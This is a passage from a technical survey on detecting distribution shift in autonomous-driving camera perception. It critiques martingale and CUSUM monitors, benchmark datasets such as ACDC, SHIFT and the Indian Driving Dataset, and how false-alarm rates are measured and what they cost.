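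| Monitor | False alarms in 108 ordinary episodes | Misses in 92 shifted episodes | Average delay, frames | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder copies | 0–2 | 0 | 17.6–19.8 | 19–75 ms |
| Feature distance | 0–2 | 0 | 12.0–20.9 | 2 ms |

At 20 frames a second, the delays are 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, and a car at 97 km/h travels 16 to 28 m in that time. Each delay starts when the rain setting passes 20, so part of it may be the time the rain took to become clearly heavier. The autoencoder monitor with 20 copies takes about 75 ms per frame, so it can't keep up with a camera that produces one every 50 ms.

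The statistical argument for the autoencoder monitor has a gap. Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that the p-values are independent and uniform because they treat the copies as exchangeable. The copies are exchangeable with each other, since they are random draws based on the same frame, but independent p-values would also require them to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. They are not, because they all share one frame. If the decoder can't reproduce a sign in that frame, every copy has a large error. A single frame whose ten copies each had a p-value of 0.05 would raise the power martingale to 3,125. If copies always agreed like this, about 5% of ordinary frames would reach that value, while independence guarantees at most 0.032%.

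The feature monitor relies on successive frames being exchangeable within a short window, which isn't enough either. Ten identical frames are exchangeable, since reordering them changes nothing, but they all have the same p-value. The p-value formula also leaves out the new frame, so a single frame that scores above all calibration images gets a p-value of zero, which makes the power martingale infinite.

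The low false alarm counts therefore depend on the thresholds, not on the martingale guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't describe using separate episodes to do so. If they used the 200 test episodes, the results are optimistic. The test also included little ordinary driving, about 13 minutes in total if each of the 108 episodes lasted 7 seconds, like the one they describe in detail. Even no false alarms in that time would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14 an hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about false alarms, though it does provide good evidence that combining frames can detect heavy simulated rain within about a second.

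### Telling new episodes from old ones

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, bet on a classifier's guesses instead of p-values. If nothing has changed, no classifier can tell new data from old better than by chance. The method treats a whole run of a robot as one episode, and in the main experiments takes one random image from each:

1. Hold back a random part of the old images. Train a small network on pairs of the remaining ones to recognise which image in each pair is more recent.
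2. Pair the image from a new episode with a held-back image, and let the network guess which is newer.
3. Update the capital, add the new image to the recent training examples, and train the network further before the next episode.

After *n* episodes with *c* correct guesses, the capital is

*M*ₙ = *e*^*c* / (0.5 + 0.5*e*)^*n*

Each correct guess multiplies the running score by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Raising the score from 1 to the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses. This threshold limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

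The guarantee requires exchangeable episodes, and Luo and colleagues warn against using frames from the same run. Their proof assumes that the guesses are exchangeable and that each has an even chance of being right, but it needs the stronger condition that each guess has an even chance given all the earlier ones. If the guesses were all right or all wrong, with equal probability, they would meet the stated assumption and still cause a false alarm half the time. Pairing every new image with a held-back image that the method has not used before would ensure the stronger condition, but the tests without a shift had more new images than held-back ones. The violation seems to have been mild, since 2 of 300 such trials raised a false alarm.

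The claim of detection up to 11 times faster comes from simulated aircraft taxiing as evening falls. The new method raised its alarm after 14.45 runs on average, close to the minimum of 13. A conformal martingale on the raw images took 161.18 runs and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. The same martingale with features from a pre-trained network took 37.44 runs, so the new method was 2.6 times faster than the better baseline. The classifier may also have had an advantage, because its training images came from the morning and the afternoon, and it could have learned from them how daylight changes.

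The gains were smaller on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where the new method needed an average of 59 images to detect the shift, compared with 79 for the feature-based martingale. For compression damage, the new method was slower, taking 316 images compared with 36. For a car, 14 runs could mean 14 drives, which a fleet can collect in minutes but one vehicle can't. Luo and colleagues intend the method for decisions about later deployments, not for interventions during an episode.

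Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a related method that also keeps learning what has changed. Before each observation *x*ₜ, it chooses a function *h*ₜ that it expects to be higher after a shift. The return is the difference between *h*ₜ(*x*ₜ) and the average of *h*ₜ over a fixed calibration set, and the evidence accumulates as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

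*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁)(1 + *λ*ₜ*r*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the return and *λ*ₜ the size of the bet. The guarantee on the average time to a false alarm is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments. It assumes independent observations, and the tests used streams of text and images from outside driving.

### Thirty traffic cameras in New York

Khalili and colleagues ran the largest test of delay on real video, but they used fixed cameras rather than cameras on moving cars. Their private collection covers 1,440 hours from 30 intersections, about half of them ordinary, with 679 shifts that lasted from three minutes to over twelve hours. The shifts include rain, construction work, rare vehicles, and artificially added camera tilt and lens obstruction.

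STREAM-OOD estimates how long the current conditions have lasted. At each frame, it updates the probability of every possible starting time, using the novelty score and the probability that conditions have just changed. Older methods of this kind use a constant for the probability of a change. STREAM-OOD computes it with a small neural network from the current score, the score's latest change and recent average, and a signal that controls updates to the reference data.

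| Rule | Average delay, frames | False alarms per hour | Alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant probability of change | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Constant probability, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned probability of change | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned rule was better on every measure, although it had the advantage of training on labelled starts and ends of shifts. On ten intersections left out of this training, it had a delay of 3.2 frames and 1.7 false alarms an hour. At 1.6 an hour, the 739 ordinary hours would contain about 1,180 false alarms, more than the number of real shifts. A moving car would probably have more false alarms, because its background changes constantly, unlike a fixed camera's.

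Counting the alarms per shift is useful alongside measuring detection delay. A rule that detects a rainstorm immediately but stops and restarts its alarm ten times would be hard for the rest of the vehicle to use.

### Mud, dusk and a new city

A splash of mud changes the score within one frame and stays on the lens. If it raises the score by five standard deviations, the CUSUM with a threshold of 9.3 raises an alarm after about three frames. An unusual sign with equally high scores would also trigger the alarm. A count rule can separate the two if *k* is larger than the number of frames a passing object normally stays in view. If the rule requires 20 high-scoring frames out of 30, the ten-frame sign can't cause an alarm alone, but the mud causes one after a second. This rule suits sudden faults best when the car can tolerate that delay. A direct check is faster for a camera that delivers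 black images or none.

Dusk is difficult to detect for any monitor that compares the present with the recent past. If the score rises steadily by three standard deviations over half an hour, it rises by only 0.1 standard deviations in any one minute. The monitor should therefore compare frames with a fixed reference, and a CUSUM is a good choice because it adds up small differences. With a threshold of 9.3 and independent frames, it would typically raise an alarm about three minutes after the light began to fade. For a change that is slow even from one drive to the next, such as a lens becoming cloudy, recency prediction with one image per drive is a better match.

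The first alarm in a new city is useful, but the usual practice of resetting a CUSUM to zero after each one would produce nearly 3,800 alarms an hour for a shift of one standard deviation. The monitor should instead keep a single alarm active until the scores have been ordinary for some time. The decision to collect data and retrain the detector can wait for evidence from many drives. Martingales are best suited to this decision, because separate drives are much closer to exchangeable than frames are. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) runs three martingales, each based on a different part of the training data, and recommends retraining when two of them reach 100.

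The p-values for this purpose should come from a fixed calibration set. Vovk's original version ranks each observation among all the earlier ones in the stream, so after enough driving in the new city, its streets look ordinary. Automatic updates to the reference data can also make the monitor worse. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors that added presumed outliers to their own reference data scored up to 0.163 lower in AUROC than versions that were never updated. This happened when real outliers were rare and came in bursts, as they would in most driving. The paper also proves that a harmless change in ordinary data can produce the same unlabelled stream as contamination by outliers, which is another reason to have someone check recordings before they become reference data.

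## Testing a monitor on benchmark datasets

Once a team has chosen a score, a threshold and a rule for combining frames, it can test the complete monitor on recordings that contain a known shift. This test can reveal shifts that the monitor misses, but only of the kinds in the recordings. The choice of ordinary frames matters just as much, because an unsuitable set can make a poor monitor look perfect.

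### A test protocol

1. Name the reference data, including the camera, places, weather and dates.
2. Choose the shifts by type and strength, and include mild ones. A monitor that detects only dense fog will do very well on a test set that contains no other kind.
3. Keep each drive on one side of every split.
4. Fix the threshold before scoring any test frames.
5. Report the result for each shift separately, with an interval.

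Splitting a driving dataset by video could put two parts of the same trip on opposite sides of the split. BDD100K, for example, contains 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each from more than 50,000 trips, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), or up to two videos per trip on average. Altered copies of a frame, such as a foggy version, also belong on the same side as the original.

Keser and colleagues describe setting an alarm threshold with a few ordinary and a few shifted samples. This threshold does not affect their AUROC or FPR95 results, but the alarm rates it produces might not carry over to other kinds of shift.

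The confidence interval for a monitor's miss rate should reflect the number of drives. The Indian Driving Dataset has 10,004 images from 182 drives. If a monitor misses 10% of the images and they are independent, the 95% interval is about 10% ± 0.6 points. If the monitor either catches or misses all the images from a given drive, the interval widens to about ± 4.4 points. Resampling whole drives to compute the interval accounts for this dependence.

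### What each collection can show

Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to the clear images of Cityscapes, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes. Each foggy frame has a clear version with the same street, traffic and camera, so any difference between their scores comes from the editing. The fog comes in several strengths, so a test can measure how detection falls as the fog thins. But synthetic fog only approximates real fog, and a monitor may respond to traces of the editing.

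The BRAVO Challenge, a competition for segmentation networks, applied other changes to Cityscapes validation images. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, list 500 images with raindrops on the lens, 308 with light flares, 656 with inserted objects from 26 classes, and 329 with random backgrounds. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), by one of the winning teams, says the object set was made from 656 validation images. Cityscapes has only 500, so some originals must appear more than once, and a confidence interval should treat images made from the same original as one unit. The challenge scored individual pixels rather than whole frames, so a team testing a whole-frame monitor has to decide whether a frame with one small inserted object should raise an alarm.

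*ACDC* (2021) contains 4,006 images of real driving scenes, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each is paired with an image of the same scene in normal conditions, so a monitor can't succeed just by detecting a change of city. The dataset includes only intense conditions, which makes it a poor test of thin fog. The camera was also mounted outside the windscreen for the normal and night recordings but behind it for fog, rain and snow. Glass adds reflections and can reduce contrast, so a monitor's success in those three conditions could come partly from detecting the windscreen.

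ACDC's test sets are also small. *BTSeg* (2023) reports 100 validation images for each condition, with 106 for night, and 500 test images. Keser and colleagues used the validation images. A miss rate of 4% on 100 images has a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%, even if the images are independent, so a difference of one snowy image is not enough to rank two encoders. *BTSeg* also describes a set of 922 adverse images selected from four other collections. This set includes combined conditions such as rain at night, but its images come from different cameras.

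Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) emphasise the variety of places and weather in *BDD100K*, their collection of driving videos. A team can fit a monitor to the clear daytime videos and test it on the night or rain videos, as Ranjbar's group did. However, some conditions are much rarer than others. Because conditions also stay the same throughout each video, the collection can be used to test whether a monitor detects rain, but not how quickly it detects the start of rain.

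Simulation can provide that missing transition. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,250 sequences recorded in the CARLA simulator with fixed conditions and 600 in which conditions change gradually. The changing sequences go from day to night, or from clear weather to rain, fog or cloud, and then back, so testers can measure how long an alarm takes to start and to stop. Of the 600, 500 last 40 seconds, 80 are ten times as long and 20 are a hundred times as long, so the same change occurs at three speeds.

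Sun and colleagues found similar drops in accuracy on their simulated dataset, SHIFT, and the real dataset BDD100K, and concluded that results from their simulator transfer to real roads. However, for a segmenter trained on clear days, calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 3.3% to 64.3% in SHIFT's simulated rain but fell from 9.6% to 7.7% in BDD100K's real rain. A monitor's scores could differ just as much between simulated and real rain.

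| Material | Labels | Ordinary frames for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | Class of each pixel | The unaltered originals |
| BRAVO synthetic sets | Class of each pixel, inserted objects | The unaltered originals |
| ACDC | Class of each pixel, objects, regions too unclear to label with certainty | Same routes in clear weather, camera sometimes mounted differently |
| BDD100K | Weather, time of day, boxes in 100,000 images, pixel classes in 10,000 | Clear daytime videos from other trips |
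| Indian Driving Dataset | Pixels in 34 classes | None from the same camera in a familiar city |
| SHIFT | Conditions, boxes, pixel classes and depth in every frame | Clear daytime frames from the same simulator |

### The camera confound

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Indian Driving Dataset, a natural test of whether a monitor detects an unfamiliar country. But when the ordinary frames come from Cityscapes, the two sets also differ in lens, colour processing, crop and compression. Cityscapes frames measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. According to *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025), the Indian frames were recorded in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and most are 1080p, with a few at 720p and other sizes. An encoder that resizes every frame to a square therefore distorts the two sets by different amounts.

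A monitor that responded only to such differences could separate the collections perfectly but would raise no alarm if the Cityscapes car drove through Hyderabad. The near-perfect separation that Keser and colleagues report for Indian images can't rule this out.

Two other results from Keser and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. Lost and Found and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan both show real objects on the road, but only Lost and Found was recorded in conditions that match Cityscapes. With normalizing flows, monitors using eight different encoders missed between 16% and 76% of the Lost and Found frames. On the obstacle track, six of the eight missed practically none. Keser and colleagues attribute the high detection rates on the obstacle track to the combination of new objects and new surroundings, but a change of camera would explain them equally well.

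The cleanest control is to use the same camera, in the same position, for ordinary and shifted frames. Matched routes also remove differences between places, although the season and traffic may still differ. To use this control when testing on a new country, the team would have to take its own car there, or at least its own camera.

An easier control is to test the monitor on a second ordinary dataset from another camera, such as clear German streets from KITTI for a monitor fitted to Cityscapes. If the monitor also rejects nearly all of these images, its alarms on Indian streets are no evidence that it detects anything specific to India. Hashemi's monitor would have failed this check, since it raised an alarm on every KITTI frame. If a monitor accepts most of the second dataset, the camera is a less likely explanation for the Indian alarms but still a possible one, because the Indian cameras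 may differ from the Cityscapes camera in ways that the KITTI camera does not.

It also helps to crop and resize both sets to the same shape and compress them with the same settings. This takes little work, but it can't remove traces of earlier compression or differences between lenses and sensors.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it can't be used to tell whether a monitor's threshold is badly chosen. It also doesn't account for how rare shifts are, although rare shifts lower the share of alarms that are correct, just as rare outlier points do in lidar scans. If 1% of frames on the road are shifted, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 5% of ordinary frames, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

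AUROC also doesn't measure detection delay, because it doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A monitor that misses the first ten seconds of every fog bank can have the same AUROC as one that misses the same number of frames scattered throughout.

AUROC also does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In SHIFT, an object detector trained on clear days had a mean average precision of 46.9% on clear days, 47.4% under partly cloudy skies, 41.3% in rain and 15.4% at night. An alarm under partly cloudy skies counts as much towards AUROC as one at night. Harm also depends on the task. Rain lowered this detector's score by less than six points, but it reduced a segmenter's mIoU from 83.6% to 54.6%. Evaluations should therefore report the perception network's accuracy next to the alarm rate for each shift. The separate test described earlier is still needed to show whether the alarm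 adds anything to the network's own outputs.

### Seven measures for one monitor

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework with six test cases and seven measures in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*. The table shows their results for a simple monitor of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The monitor's novelty score is one minus the highest class probability, and the unfamiliar images come from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

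| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Ranking of unfamiliar above ordinary images | 0.857 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 0.836 |
| TPR05 | Unfamiliar images caught with 5% false alarms | 0.284 |
| P95 | Share of alarms that are correct when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images | 0.623 |
| FNR95 | Unfamiliar images still accepted when the monitor rejects 95% of ordinary ones | 0.0022 |
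| CBPL | Share of all images it can accept while keeping the classifier's original accuracy | 0.2264 |
| CBFAD | Share of all images it can accept with no unfamiliar image among them | 0 |

The monitor catches only 28% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.857. Its FPR95 is therefore 0.72 when ordinary images are the positives. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, treat unfamiliar images as the positives. By that definition, the FPR95 is about 0.57, calculated from the P95 (precision at 95% recall) of 0.623 and the equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images in the test.

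The last two measures connect the monitor to the classifier's errors. In his thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) recommends curves of risk against coverage because safety engineers can write requirements in those terms.

However, coverage depends on the mix of test images. In the 2019 paper, a variational autoencoder trained on a sunny simulated motorway separated both foggy motorway images and city streets from ordinary images with an AUROC of 1. CBFAD was 0.5 for fog and 0.62 for city streets, which are the shares of ordinary images in the two test sets (788 of 1,575 and 788 of 1,276). The histograms showed that the scores of city images were much closer to those of ordinary images than the scores of foggy images were, although the higher CBFAD suggests that the city was easier to detect. A report should therefore include the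 histograms. The framework also defines test cases with real night and rain drives, but the paper gives no results for them.

The results again depend on the network. In the later study, the detector ODIN separated random noise from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.998 on one network and 0.055 on another, although both were trained with the same procedure. The team should test the monitor with the exact network weights it intends to put in the car.

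### Software for comparing monitors

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present *Monitizer*, a tool with 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 networks. It tunes a monitor for a stated goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. It tunes on validation images kept separate from the test images, and reports results for each kind of shift separately, with optional confidence intervals.

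Their results for a digit classifier are a good reason to report each shift separately. GradNorm had the highest AUROC in the comparison on noisy images, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0 on images with inverted colours, meaning it scored practically every inverted digit as more familiar than the ordinary ones. A Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 0.66 on noise and 1.00 on inverted colours. Averaging over the two shifts would hide GradNorm's complete failure on inverted colours. The tool's datasets contain digits, clothing, traffic signs and other single-subject pictures, so a driving team would have to supply its own frames and network.

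### Accepting or rejecting the whole image

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduces a task in which an object detector has to accept or reject each image. In the driving version, the detector trains on nuImages, and the ordinary test set is 45,000 images from BDD100K. This controls for the camera confound, because a detector that rejected every image from an unfamiliar camera would fail.

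The test also includes corrupted copies of the ordinary images at three strengths. The detector must accept the copies at the two milder strengths and may reject those at the strongest without penalty. This suits a system that should keep working in light fog, but a shift monitor would be penalized for correctly detecting that fog. The detector must also reject another 110,000 images that contain none of its classes. These show everyday scenes, plants and animals, and house numbers, so success on them is only weak evidence of how well it would perform on unfamiliar streets.

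The baseline monitor scores each image by averaging one minus the confidence of its three most confident detections. With the detector Faster R-CNN, it separated ordinary from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.97. To set a threshold without unfamiliar images, Oksuz and colleagues blacked out the labelled objects in validation images and treated the results as images to reject. On the everyday-photograph version of the task, this threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 83.2% for one set by the usual 95% rule. Balanced accuracy here is the harmonic mean of the shares of correct decisions on ordinary and unfamiliar images, so a monitor that accepts everything scores zero.

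Balanced accuracy is more useful than the final mark for comparing monitors, because the final mark also depends on the quality of the detections on ordinary and corrupted images. In the driving version, Faster R-CNN had a balanced accuracy of 91.0% and a final mark of 43.0%. Another detector, ATSS, made worse decisions, with a balanced accuracy of 85.8%, but its better detections gave it a higher final mark of 44.7%. Even perfect decisions would have raised Faster R-CNN's final mark only to 43.6%.

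### An invented test report

The monitor and all the numbers below are invented, to illustrate what a complete report contains.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Mahalanobis distance on a detector's pooled backbone features |
| Reference data | 400 clear daytime drives in German cities, camera A |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of frames in 150 other ordinary drives, fixed before the test |
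| Alarm rule | At least 20 flagged frames out of 30 |
| Split and intervals | Split by drive, 95% intervals from resampling drives |
| Delay | 30 drives from clear air into dense fog: median 4 seconds after visibility fell below 200 m, longest 31 seconds, no alarm in two drives |

| Test set | Drives | Frames flagged | AUROC | Objects the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, camera A | 60 | 1.3% (0.7–2.2%) | – | 9% |
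| Clear day, camera B, same routes | 40 | 96% (92–99%) | 1.00 | 10% |
| Light fog, camera A | 25 | 22% (13–33%) | 0.85 | 10% |
| Dense fog, camera A | 20 | 91% (82–97%) | 0.99 | 34% |
| Night, camera A, same routes | 40 | 97% (94–99%) | 1.00 | 21% |
| Indian cities, other cameras | 182 | 99% (98–100%) | 1.00 | 27% |

The team could claim from these results that the monitor detects darkness and most dense fog on camera A, but not that it detects unfamiliar cities, because it flagged clear German streets seen through camera B almost as often as Indian ones. The monitor missed most frames in light fog, but the detector worked nearly as well there as in clear weather, so refitting the monitor for camera B would be more urgent than improving its detection of light fog.

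## Counting false alarms in ordinary driving

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames would flag about 1,800 of them. Even the monitor in the invented report, which flagged 1.3% of frames on clear days, would flag 468 an hour. Flagged frames tend to come in runs, so the car would react fewer than 468 times.

### From flagged frames to alarms

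If an alarm is a run of consecutive flagged frames, the number of alarms an hour is the number of flagged frames divided by the average length of a run. The table assumes that the monitor flags 5% of frames and that the car drives at 50 km/h:

| Average run | Alarms an hour | Alarms per kilometre | Time in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one frame (independent frames) | 1,710 | 34 | 3 minutes an hour |
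| 2 seconds | 90 | 1.8 | 3 minutes an hour |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 0.12 | 3 minutes an hour |

The time in alarm is the same in every row. A team can also lower the count by merging runs that are a few seconds apart, without changing the monitor. Reports of a false alarm rate therefore need to state the merging rule, and preferably the share of ordinary driving time spent in alarm.

Definitions of a false alarm also differ. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a monitor that predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision, and they call an alarm false if no real hazard occurs during it or in the three seconds after it. Khalili and colleagues call an alarm false if it doesn't overlap any real shift. By this rule, an alarm that starts two hours before a rainstorm and lasts until the rain begins is not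 false, which is another reason to report the time in alarm.

### Most alarms are false when shift is rare

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

*P*(shift | alarm) = *P*(alarm | shift)*P*(shift) / [*P*(alarm | shift)*P*(shift) + *P*(alarm | no shift)*P*(no shift)]

Suppose a car drives into unfamiliar conditions once in 50 hours, or one minute in 3,000. The monitor has a 90% chance of raising an alarm in that minute. It also raises one false alarm an hour, so the probability of an alarm in an ordinary minute is 1/60. In any given minute, the probability of a genuine alarm is 0.9/3,000 = 0.0003 and the probability of any alarm is about 0.017, so only 1.8% of alarms are genuine, or one in 57.

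| False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 hours | 15% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 95% |

Catching more of the real shifts hardly helps. A monitor that caught every shift but still raised one false alarm an hour would increase the share of alarms that are genuine to only 2.0%. In this example, most alarms can be genuine only if false alarms are rarer than real shifts.

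### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose false alarms occur independently at a rate of *r* an hour. The probability that a test of *T* hours contains none is

*e*^(−*rT*)

The probability of seeing no false alarms in a test of length *T* falls to 5% when the false alarm rate *r* is about 3/*T*. At 95% confidence, a test without false alarms therefore supports only the claim that *r* is below 3/*T*. For the braking experiment of Cai and Koutsoukos, *T* is about 13 minutes, which gives the limit of 14 false alarms an hour.

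Supporting a rate of one in 100 hours takes 300 hours without a single false alarm, and more if the test contains any:

| False alarms in the test | Hours needed | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 km |
| 1 | 474 | 23,700 km |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 km |
| 5 | 1,051 | 52,600 km |

These are the shortest tests that could succeed, and a good monitor may well fail them. A monitor whose true rate is one false alarm in 200 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 hours without one. To give that monitor an 80% chance of passing, the team would have to plan a test of about 1,900 hours and allow up to 12 false alarms.

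The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent. A hundred cars could collect 300 hours in an afternoon, but they would all drive under the same low sun or clouds. One car could collect as many by driving the same commute for most of a year, but it would pass the same bridges each day. As with calibration, the hours should come from many routes, seasons and vehicles.

### What researchers have counted on real roads

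None of the studies of activation-based shift monitors cited here gives a false alarm count from a production fleet, whether per frame, hour or kilometre. Carmakers may have such counts and keep them private. In his 2023 thesis, Henriksson listed tests on further real-world scenarios as future work.

Published rates for activation monitors are mostly shares of test images, which do not convert directly into driving time. In their 2018 paper on activation patterns, Cheng and colleagues tested a stop sign monitor on images that all showed a stop sign. It flagged 4.58% of them, and they infer that without a shift it would stay silent for 95.42% of its operating time. But a car sees a stop sign for a few seconds at a time, so the rate on the road depends on how many signs it passes, and neighbouring frames of the same sign would probably raise alarms together.

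The best count from moving vehicles still comes from the truck tests of the lidar noise formula, which gave one false flag an hour, or one every 64 km. The formula doesn't use network activations, and each flag marks a single scan, so several flags could belong to one event. The traffic camera test by Khalili and colleagues gives 1.6 false alarms an hour, but the cameras were stationary.

Xiong and colleagues counted alarm events on real drives from nuScenes. Their monitor reads a planning network's internal features and its predictions of where other road users will go. It predicts errors rather than detecting shift. They counted a "collision" whenever the plan came within 1 m of a road user in the recording. At one false alarm every two minutes, the better of their two versions detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71%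 to 84%. They state that the 50 minutes of validation driving are too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. By the calculation above, even 50 minutes with no false alarms would support only an upper limit of 3.6 an hour.

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) uses the term "false alarm budget" for the number of false alarms that a fleet operator can process. Its monitor reads time series from vehicles rather than camera frames. It detected 52.9% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5% and 23.4% at 1%. Whether 1% is a strict budget, as the paper calls it, depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. At one decision a second, it would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

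### Two studies of driver takeovers

Two studies from 2026 show how much the unit matters. Both use recordings of ordinary driving, but their models predict when a driver will take back control from an assistance system, and neither study tests a shift detector.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. One of their models follows a car that is closing in on the vehicle ahead, over a window of up to three seconds, and estimates every quarter of a second the chance that the assistance system is about to disengage. With a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of these intervals, the model gave them in 5.3% of intervals but in 10.0% of windows, because a window counts as a false alarm if any of its intervals does. The windows contained about nine intervals on average, so independent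 false alarms would have affected more than a third of windows, which means the false alarms must have clustered, as flagged frames do.

Wang and Zhou point out that neither figure is a rate per driving hour. They sampled the windows from approaches to another vehicle, so the hourly rate depends on how often a car makes such an approach. At ten approaches an hour, the 10.0% figure would mean one false alarm an hour, and at 60 an hour in dense traffic it would mean six. A false alarm rate of 5.3% can also describe two different thresholds, depending on whether it counts intervals or windows. The model detected 57% of takeovers at the threshold that raised false alarms in 5.3% of intervals, but 48% at the stricter threshold that raised them in 5.3% of windows.

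Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, did measure false alarms by the hour, on about 16 to 17 hours of test driving. The table gives the best share of events that any of the tested models detected:

| Event to detect or predict | 0.5 false alarms an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, with the driver's pedal and steering inputs visible | 26.7% | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| Driver switches the assistance on | 4.1% | 7.3% | 11.5% |
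| Takeover, before the driver acts | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Allowing four times as many false alarms raised the first figure by less than six percentage points. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on the same drives they tested on. At one false alarm an hour, there are only about 16 in total, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 an hour. Wang and colleagues count each three-second period with an alarm separately, so a nine-second false alarm counts three times, whereas Khalili and colleagues would count it once.

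A larger share of alarms are correct when takeovers are common, as they were in the test drives, which contained 217. At one false alarm an hour, the best model detected about 61 of them and raised about 16 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms were correct. If takeovers happened only once in 50 hours, like the shift in the earlier example, about one in 180 of the same model's alarms would be correct.

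### Signs, tunnels and software updates

Whether an alarm in a tunnel is false depends on the reference data. A team therefore has to decide which driving conditions the monitor should accept before counting false alarms, and then sort the alarms by cause.

There is little published evidence about those causes of false alarms beyond the speed limit sign in the braking experiment and the power lines and vegetation that the trucks passed. Cai and Koutsoukos expect that some ordinary sights will always be new to the monitor, however much training data it has. The other suspected causes are inferred from how cameras and networks work.

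A tunnel replaces daylight with lamps, and at the exit the camera may produce almost white frames until its exposure adapts. Low sun causes flare and long shadows, but only at certain hours and in certain directions, so a detector could raise an alarm at every westward bend of a winding road. These alarms recur at the same places, so a commuter whose route includes a tunnel that triggers them might get two a day even when the fleet's average rate is low.

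A new region changes buildings, vegetation and road markings together, and the change lasts. A new camera also causes a lasting change across the whole image, but only for one car. A software update could be worse because it reaches the whole fleet at once. New image processing alters every frame, and a retrained detector produces different features even from identical frames.

Software updates are probably the easiest cause of false alarms to deal with. Before release, the team can run stored raw recordings through the new software, refit the score and recalibrate the threshold. To reduce false alarms from tunnels and low sun, it can add drives with those conditions to the reference data and hold some back to check the effect. But dark tunnel frames may have features similar to those of a half-blocked lens, so adding them could cause the detector to miss a lens fault. The team should repeat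 its tests for missed shifts after every such addition.

Requiring the score to stay high for several seconds removes most false alarms from signs and tunnel exits, but not those from a 2 km tunnel, which takes 90 seconds to drive through at 80 km/h. A separate threshold for tunnels, like the one for night driving, would help.

### What one alarm costs

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them, and saving a clip is the mildest response. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) defines a trigger for data collection as a function that returns true or false for each data point, and a novelty score with a threshold is one such function. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and each has one false alarm an hour and saves a 20-second clip for it. The sensors in the project behind *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) produce about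 33.3 GB per kilometre, so a clip recorded at 50 km/h takes about 9 GB and the fleet uploads about 9 TB a day. If a person needs two minutes to review each clip, a day's clips take about 33 hours. An operator could tolerate one false alarm per car per hour, perhaps by reviewing only a sample of the clips.

When a false alarm slows the car, it affects the passengers and the traffic behind. Salvi and colleagues note that unnecessary interventions make perception less available. If each alarm slows the car for 30 seconds, one false alarm an hour affects less than 1% of driving time, but 90 an hour would affect up to 75%.

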